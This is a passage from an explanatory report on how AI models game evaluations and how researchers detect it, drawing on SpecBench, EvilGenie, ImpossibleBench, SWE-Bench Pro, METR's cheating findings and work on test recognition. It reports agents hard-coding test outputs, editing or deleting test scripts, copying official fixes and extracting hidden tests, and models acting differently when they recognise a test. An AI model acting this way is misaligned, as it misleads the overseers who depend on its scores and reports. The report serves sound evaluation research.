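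The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. With 1,205 problems, a score of 70% has a margin of about 2.6 points from sampling alone, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. But almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. These models could still reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

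The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to filter the data for only its largest model. Zhang and colleagues therefore think strong models had more likely learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen the answers.

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. The best models scored above 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, which leaves almost no room for a gap between scores on the two tests, and the researchers had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

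Newer benchmarks are often successors to older ones rather than parallel versions of equal difficulty. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a new set of software engineering tasks, and the best models solved 23% of them, compared with more than 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks were deliberately harder and often required changes to several files, so the drop does not measure gaming.

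### SpecBench and the growth of the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests that combine features covered by the visible tests. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its solution. Two of the three search methods used the score on the visible tests to choose which version to build on or keep.

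Every model came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is little help in predicting the gap for a particular program. Some of the suites are also small. The SQL database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each failure adds 9 points to the gap.

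These examples show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible | Hidden | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The lookup table is plainly gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. The search program dropped it for the table, which had a higher visible score, so selecting by the target measure made the result worse.

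### Gaps without gaming, and gaming without a gap

Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap reflects gaming. The hidden tests add no requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites. But an unfinished program can also fail the hidden tests without any gaming.

Suppose an agent fixes every fault that the visible tests reveal, and each interaction between two features then works 95% of the time. A hidden test that depends on three interactions passes 86% of the time, and one that depends on ten passes 60% of the time. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is then 14 or 40 points, even though the agent took no shortcuts. Larger programs have more interactions, so honest errors would also make the gap grow with code size.

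In the paper's SQL database example, each feature worked alone, but the code for grouping rows could not use columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Features that work alone still have some value, so the hidden failures partly reflect a low carry-over rate. They may also reflect narrowing, if the agent neglected the connections between features because no visible test required them.

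One way to tell whether the agent can't connect features or just has no reason to is to show it some combined tests. When the researchers did this, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to connect the features. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points with more visible tests. It barely changed on several other tasks, and the researchers suspect that those combinations were too hard.

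Claude's C Compiler is a clearer counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite, so its gap cannot come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests. Almost all the failures were among 61 tests that check whether the compiler rejects an invalid program. Neither SpecBench's visible tests nor the developers' suite included tests of this kind. The compiler was therefore weak at rejecting invalid programs, but it had almost no gap on valid ones.

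Differences in ability may also explain why weaker models have larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found that weaker models matched stronger ones on the visible tests but scored much lower on the hidden ones. The weaker models may have gamed more, or they may have been less able to build a program whose parts work together. Lack of ability is at least as good an explanation, since these models mostly produced isolated features rather than deliberate exploits.

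A gap of zero does not guarantee good work either. Some compilers in SpecBench had no gap because they did not work at all. Gaming can also leave no gap, as Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found in *Building to the Test*. They asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could reuse. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration app. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run these tests and see which failed, but could not read them.

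Without access to the test suite, the agents passed 148 to 189 tests, and the libraries were real but incomplete. With access, they passed 221 or 222 in every run except one, in which the agent never ran the suite. But in seven of the runs with access, at least one of four main parts of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had put the behaviour directly into the demonstration app. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, while in another, where the app used the library, 12 failed. More hidden tests of the app's behaviour would have missed the problem, because the app behaved correctly.

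Access to the tests also helped honest work, so a higher score with visible tests is not in itself a sign of gaming. In four runs, the agents passed all 222 tests with the audited parts of the library fully in use. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that extend existing software. Results rose by 4 to 5 points when the agents could see the tests from earlier requests, whether agents or people had written the existing code. The tests helped the agents keep existing features working and showed them names and conventions that later code needed.

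### EvilGenie and the six suspicious solutions

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) had people check what hidden tests catch. They released the benchmark in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder with the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could read or change both. The researchers hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, with a maximum of 10.

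The first of three detectors flagged programs that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden test. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was a language model that was given the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

Gabor and colleagues call a solution a hack if it contains stored answers to particular tests or tampers with the tests. A heuristic is a partial method that happens to work on many of the tests, such as solving small inputs properly and answering 0 for every large one. They treat heuristics as misbehaviour but not as clear reward hacking. Under this report's definition, a heuristic is gaming if it raises the score without solving the problem.

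On nine problems, the tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers. These are the results for the other 145, converted from percentages into counts:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Stored answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the test script | 0 | 0 | 1 |
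| Heuristic | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Deleted the test script | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini's changes did not raise its score. It deleted the script only after its programs had passed, apparently to tidy up, and the program it submitted after changing the script was correct. Hacks were far more common on the nine faulty problems, where Codex produced four, Claude three and Gemini two.

Claude's results show how well the hidden tests separated honest work from gaming:

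| Claude's solutions | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Only one of the six solutions that passed just the visible tests was a hack. Three were heuristics, and two were legitimate programs that were too slow to pass a hidden test.

Three heuristics passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. The original tests for the problem covered its possible inputs poorly, and splitting them at random gave the hidden tests the same weakness. Two hacks failed even the visible tests, according to the table, although the text says three. Claude had stored answers for only a few tests, and in many such cases it then tried to write a real solution. Hidden tests cannot detect these hacks, but the hacks do not inflate the score because they fail the visible tests.

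Claude passed the visible tests on 70 of the 145 problems and all the tests on 64, a gap of 6 problems, or 4.1 percentage points. Hacks and heuristics accounted for 7 of the 70 visible-test passes, or 4.8% of all problems. The two figures are close only by luck, because the gap included two honest errors and omitted three heuristics that passed all the tests.

Gabor and colleagues preferred the language model judge, and used it without hidden tests when they later evaluated more models. Among the solutions from Codex and Claude, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged one solution on the 145 sound problems and missed no known hack. But the comparison includes only 12 positive cases by the paper's count, and its tables add up to 11, of which 4 were on sound problems. A judge that catches four out of four could still miss up to about half of such hacks in general (the 95% upper limit is 53%). The researchers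 also didn't review every unflagged program, so a hack that escaped all the detectors would not count as a miss.

Hidden tests cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive text in a program cannot change their results. On sound problems, no hack that relied on stored answers or altered tests passed both suites, so hidden tests can serve as a first filter. Judges may also do worse on larger programs than on contest problems, whose solutions are short enough to read at once.

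### One model, three scores

How evaluators treat detected gaming can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

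In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

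| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

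METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It can also overestimate ability, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

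### Copied fixes in SWE-Bench Pro

Hidden tests are useless when an agent can find the original fix. SWE-Bench Pro gives an agent a real software project with a known problem, then checks the agent's work with hidden tests taken from the project's original fix. The projects are public, so the fixes are on GitHub.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the official fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points of its score on the benchmark's 731 tasks.

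That measures score inflation directly, but probably not exactly. Agents sometimes fail on a second attempt at a task they can solve, and rechecking only earlier successes can only lower the score. The measurement also depended on running the same tests under different conditions. More hidden tests would not have helped, because the official fix passes any fair test of the task.

Blocking internet access removed one opportunity to game the tests but led to others. When some agents could not download a software component, they built a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit. The tests passed on the agent's own machine but failed when Dan and colleagues copied only the submitted changes to a clean machine. Before they took this precaution, an agent could have replaced the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED".

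*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) attributes some undeserved passes to gaming and others to faults in the task description or the grading. In the gaming cases, one agent downloaded the exact test file it was supposed to write, and another adjusted its output to match a leaked part of the answer.

### What a hidden suite needs

A hidden suite can reveal only the failures it covers. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, mainly because the tests were too weak. In one, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. In the data-table experiment, the researchers had to inspect the code to see whether it used the library, because the behavioural tests did not cover that requirement.

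Hidden tests must not add requirements to the instructions, or programs that follow the instructions will fail. In 141 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the main fault was that the tests depended on something the instructions left out. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, an agent could reasonably conclude from the instructions that it should use the folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". An evaluator who treated failure on the hidden test as a sign of gaming would have misjudged a reasonable solution.

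A reference solution that passes both suites proves that the tests can be satisfied, but the instructions may still be insufficient, because the tests may depend on details that only the solution's author knew. The official solution to the Mac task passed, but no agent had solved the task until Dan and colleagues added the missing detail to the instructions. To check such repairs, they asked an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution to write a program from the new instructions, and kept the repair only if that program passed.

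A perfect solution also does not show how large a gap to expect from honest but imperfect work. Evaluators could estimate this by running both suites on unfinished programs they know are genuine. The genuine C compiler that SpecBench's search program discarded had a 10-point gap, so a gap of that size on the same task would be weak evidence of gaming.

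## Answer statistics, impossible tasks and thresholds in AI evaluation

Hidden tests take work to write, and most benchmarks don't have a second set of tests. In Chicago, the pupils' answers alone were enough to identify suspect classes. Researchers have tried a similar approach with AI systems, using only the suspect model's output.

### The order of a memorised benchmark

The GSM1k results suggested that some language models had partly memorised a public benchmark, but the comparison required writing new problems. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to detect memorisation without them.

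The test relies on the order of questions in a benchmark file usually being arbitrary. The analyst joins the questions in their published order and records the probability the language model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for many random shuffles. If the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable than a shuffle. If it was trained on the file, it may have learned which question follows which, making the published order more probable.

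p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (shuffles + 1)

Suppose the analyst makes 99 shuffles and two of them are more probable than the published order. Then p is 3/100, so a result this extreme would occur 3% of the time with a model that had never seen the file. The lowest possible p with 99 shuffles is 0.01, and a p of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

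A faster version splits the file into blocks and shuffles the questions only within each block. For each block, the analyst subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. The analyst then tests whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. With 50 blocks, an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.28 and p is about 0.003.

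Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark files to see how much contamination the test could detect. The test detected all seven files that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models of the time. Excluding the MMLU exam, only one of 28 p-values was below 0.05. It was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If all 28 results were clean, at least one would be that low about 3% of the time, and they treated it as borderline.

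### What the ordering test misses

The test works only if the model saw the questions in their published order. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) calls this a strong assumption that is often false. For example, a developer might shuffle the questions or rewrite the answers before training on them.

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on benchmark questions with new worked solutions in place of the original answers. They kept the questions in groups of four, in the published order. The ordering test gave a p below 0.05 for only one of the six question sets. For MMLU, where the model had trained on the whole test set, p was 0.81. But they used only 100 questions and 10 blocks for each set, while Oren and colleagues used at least 500 questions and 50 blocks, so the smaller samples may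 explain some of the failures.

The test can also give false alarms if the published order of the questions is not arbitrary. If a benchmark groups questions about the same passage, for example, a model may find that order more probable without having seen it before. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects because the test flagged them even in models that could not have seen the questions. False alarms could also affect broad positive findings such as that of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which reports contamination by multilingual benchmarks in every open model it tested except the basic version of Gemma.

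*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a check for whether a model has memorised the order of a benchmark's examples. The analyst repeats the test with the examples in an arbitrary order, calculated from their identifiers, and expects the advantage of a memorised order to disappear. However, an arbitrary order also breaks up natural groups of examples, so the advantage would disappear whether it came from memorisation or from the grouping. A model known not to have seen the benchmark is a better control.

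A negative result is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows how much contamination the test could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for methods that score each question separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% false-alarm rate, an analyst needs roughly this many questions:

m = [2.49 / (α × e)]²

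Here α is the share of questions that the model has seen, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, the analyst needs about 100 questions when the model has seen half of them, but about 2,500 when it has seen a tenth. In trials, the formula was unreliable at the small sample sizes it gave, and Shihab and colleagues got safer estimates by simulating the planned test.

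Other detection methods have had mixed results. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. A newer method in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) needs only the model's written output and did much better. It detected 116 of 129 datasets the models had seen and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 they had not. At those rates, if one dataset in 20 were contaminated, about half of its flags would be wrong.

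All these methods look for exposure, but exposure does not always inflate a model's score. The method closest to the Chicago statistics measures performance directly. It tests whether some questions are unusually easy for models that could have seen them, compared with equally able models that could not. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that this failed with public data on 69 models. Only a few old, weak models were trained before the benchmarks came out, and no later model was similar enough in ability to compare with them. On GSM8k, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how the analysts weighted the questions. Jacob and Levitt could compare each suspect class with thousands of mostly honest ones, but far fewer uncontaminated models are available.

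### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Another approach is to change the tests so that a correct answer fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. In one problem, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which the wrong test replaces a correct one, and a "conflicting" version, which keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it.

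Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the altered tests. The researchers removed any software repair task where the official fix or an empty fix passed these tests. They couldn't check the programming problems this way because they had no official solutions for them.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback after failed attempts. Their instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. These are the pass rates that Zhong and colleagues give for three models on the conflicting software repairs:

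| Model | Standard instructions | Looser instructions | Option to stop and ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller effect |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

With 349 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the table doesn't establish which of these models games the tests most. GPT-4.1 rarely gamed them, leaving the researchers only 13 cases to classify across two versions of the agent software. The type of task also made a large difference. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off programming problems.

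The models also passed in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as counting how often a test called a function and returning a different answer the second time. Making the tests read-only would stop models from editing them, but not from counting function calls.

A pass shows that the program violates its instructions, but it isn't always clear evidence of gaming. In one task, the agent had to replace outdated option names in a database program, and the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A few agents also passed when they could not see the tests, apparently because they had written programs that tolerated unexpected requirements.

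The wording of the instructions also affects the pass rate. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. The loosest version told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that chose to pass the tests was still following part of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also passed more than 85% of the time with a version that mentioned the tests only to forbid changing them.

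### From impossible tasks to ordinary ones

The pass rate on impossible tasks does not show how often a model games ordinary ones. If an agent can solve 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and games 54% of the rest, gaming accounts for about 11% of all its results. That calculation assumes the agent treats a difficult task like an impossible one, but it might keep working on a difficult task because it is making progress. In ImpossibleBench, models gamed the altered versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks, so the rate depends on the task. Hacks in EvilGenie were also far more common on faulty problems than on sound ones.

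ImpossibleBench is more useful for testing detectors because nearly every pass is a known case of gaming. EvilGenie had only a few hacks on which to test its language model judge, while Zhong and colleagues collected more than 2,500. Their judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, detected 86% to 89% of the hacks on the programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. Opus 4 classified the compatibility argument as legitimate. The judges also flagged some passes on the original, possible tasks. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and found that most were gaming, so gaming also occurs when an honest solution exists.

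### Cutting the reasoning short

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have another model read it for signs of gaming. This fails if the reasoning looks sound but the answer came from a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much of the reasoning the model needed. (This is a different team from the one behind CHERRL.)

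Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately. On mathematics problems, the researchers sample five answers at each point and average the proxy reward. They plot that average against the share of the reasoning kept, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. In this invented example, both models earn the full reward in the end:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
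|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Uses a shortcut | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

An answer counts as a hack if it scores above the model's average from before training. This threshold requires no honest comparison model, but it assumes the starting model wasn't already using shortcuts.

The researchers planted several loopholes. In one, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The researchers labeled hacks either by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed, or by regrading the answer without the loophole.

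The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught, where 1 is perfect. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints in every problem, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole.

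TRACE could also help date the onset of gaming during training. The average score rose sharply once the model began to use the hint, and stayed flat in a model trained without one. The length of the reasoning and the divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both runs, so neither would have been a useful warning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also sorted the answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The language model identified the planted problem numbers as the loophole, which is an advantage over methods that require knowing the loophole in advance.

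However, a model can score high without exploiting a loophole. If a problem is easy, the model may know the answer before it writes anything, and it can guess on multiple-choice questions. Continuing to write after reaching the answer also raises the score. Suppose a model needs 200 words to reach an answer. If it stops there, the answer is available only at the end and the score is close to zero. If it writes another 200 words of checking, the answer is available halfway through and the score is about 0.5. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they did not test the adjustment.

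A related method exposes memorised benchmarks by removing the reasoning altogether. In *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), an auditor who could see the probabilities of one mathematics model's answers needed only 50 to 100 questions to detect deliberate contamination. An auditor who could see only whether each answer was right needed 200 to 500.

### Too few models for a bunching test

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the duties that follow, which include notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model and reporting incidents. These duties give developers a reason to limit the computation they use in training. If they do, models should bunch just below the threshold.

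No published study seems to have measured whether developers keep models just below compute thresholds, and there are too few models for a convincing test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ calculations and two above 10²⁶, which leaves about 28 between the two. If models were as dense on a logarithmic scale just below the 10²⁵ threshold as they are in that range, about eight would fall between half the threshold and the threshold itself. An analyst would need to find at least 14 there for the probability of so many occurring by chance to drop below 5%, so developers would have to hold back about six models to produce a detectable excess.

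The data on training compute are also imprecise. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for training compute, so analysts rely on outside estimates. An estimate of twice the true value would move a model from just below the threshold to well above it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the methods for counting the calculations are unclear. Such errors would spread a real cluster of models just below the threshold over a wide range.

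Even a clear excess would not prove gaming, because computing power is expensive and developers would want to train capable models with less of it anyway. A developer who trains a smaller, less capable model to avoid the duties also reduces the risk that the threshold is a proxy for.

Reported benchmark scores are a poor alternative because they rarely have a fixed pass mark and each model adds only one result. A developer usually wants to beat a rival's latest score, so the threshold keeps moving.

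A compute test may become more practical as the number of large models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ calculations by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶. The same method would then predict about 25 models between half the threshold and the threshold, and 34 would be enough to suggest bunching. That is an excess of about a third, compared with the three-quarters needed in 2025, but the excess would be visible only if developers published accurate figures.

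## How an audit measure loses its independence

A comparison with an audit measure works only if gaming raises the target metric and leaves the audit measure unchanged. This condition can hold for years and then fail. Polluters may learn when an audit takes place, an AI system may recognise the audit, or the audit questions may turn up in training data. Even a secret audit can lose its independence if a developer keeps consulting it, because the developer starts choosing models by the result.

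### A published monitoring calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets limits for particulate matter, the fine particles and dust in outdoor air. To save money, many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, and the agency publishes the dates before the year begins. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Local governments and factories therefore have a reason to keep the air clean on the sampling dates.

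Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, looked for signs of metric gaming in NASA satellite data, which also cover the days without sampling. The satellite passes at about 10:30 each morning and estimates particle levels from their effect on sunlight, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. Around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, when sampling took place.

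Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, and other comparisons also suggest that the monitoring schedule caused the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. There was no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near more than 800 sites that mostly used the same schedule for pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 sites closed, the gap near them disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the others. Polluters had therefore mostly been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than shifting them to other days.

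If the samples fell by as much as the satellite readings, the recorded average would be only about 1.3% too low. An error that small matters mainly near the limit, but the gap was largest there, at more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard. It is less clear who was responsible. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. But that amounts to about 100 extra warnings in ten years, too few to explain much of the average gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and can more easily shift production.

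Zou points out that a local government could undermine the obvious remedy, random sampling dates, by passing the dates on. Staff have to place and collect the filters by hand, so somebody must know each date in advance. More frequent sampling may be more practical. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Daily sampling costs about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily sampling would add $12 million a year to a national cost of $48 million.

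An AI developer can evaluate a model at random times at almost no expense. But timing matters less than whether the model can recognise the test, because a model in training has no access to the date.

### Tests that a car or a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers, from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still. The cars used their full emission controls only during the test and emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, led by Gregory Thompson, put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

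To expose the software, the audit had to differ from the official test in the conditions the software relied on. Repeating the test in another laboratory would not have worked, because the steering wheel would still have been motionless. The on-road data that revealed the gap in fuel consumption also differed from the official test in these conditions.

Language models can also recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). This affected its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines where this awareness came from. During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose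 from 2% to 20.6%. That stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks.

On tests of ability, this awareness stayed at zero, but metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use this broader term for any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. More recent training runs show similar increases. In one impossible programming task, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements.

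A held-out score can improve without any change in the model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model games 10% of ordinary tasks, but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the audit records a gaming rate of 9.8%. The recorded rate falls to 8.4% if the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, and to 2.8% if it recognises 90%.

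Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In many of the alignment tests, o3's rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose while metagaming increased. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the test rewards, so an analyst can't correct the score by assuming that recognition improved it.

Some other models rarely show in their writing that they know they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers from each of six models with publicly available parameters to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2% explicitly mentioned being tested or adapted to it. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so awareness may be more common than these answers show.

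One remedy is to audit ordinary use, much as the West Virginia researchers did. After the model has answered real requests, a developer can grade a random sample of the answers, although this raises privacy problems and real requests rarely come with a known correct answer. Another remedy is to run the same test with and without the features that reveal it is a test. Any difference in the model's behavior gives a rough idea of how much recognizing the test distorts the score.

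### Choosing by the held-out score

Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different points in training, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. The developer scores each checkpoint on a held-out test of 2,100 questions, where luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about one point. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

With errors that follow a normal curve, about one checkpoint in 100 scores at least 2.3 points too high by luck. On average, the best of 100 scores 2.5 points too high:

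| Checkpoints compared | Average overestimate for the best one (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The developer would report 72.5%, but the chosen checkpoint would average 70% on new questions. The held-out score has become a target measure, even though the training algorithm never used it. If gaming had opened a 3-point gap between the training and held-out scores, this selection would reduce the apparent gap to half a point.

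The table assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent. In practice, the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score without favoring any checkpoint. If the errors correlate at 0.75, the overestimate for the best of 100 falls from 2.5 points to 1.25.

Selection can also find real improvements. If true quality varies among the 100 checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, as large as the error, the checkpoint with the highest score is about 3.5 points above average, and half of that lead is real. Scoring only the winner on a separate set of questions gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, provided the developer doesn't choose again after a disappointing result.

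How often selection does damage depends on the task and the method. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines searches for good training settings, such as the learning rate. A search overtunes when it picks a worse setting because that setting's validation score overstates its performance. About 60% of the searches did not overtune. Repeating the validation with different splits of the data, instead of using one fixed held-out set, substantially reduced overtuning.

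### A holdout that reveals little

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to consult the same held-out data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the data:

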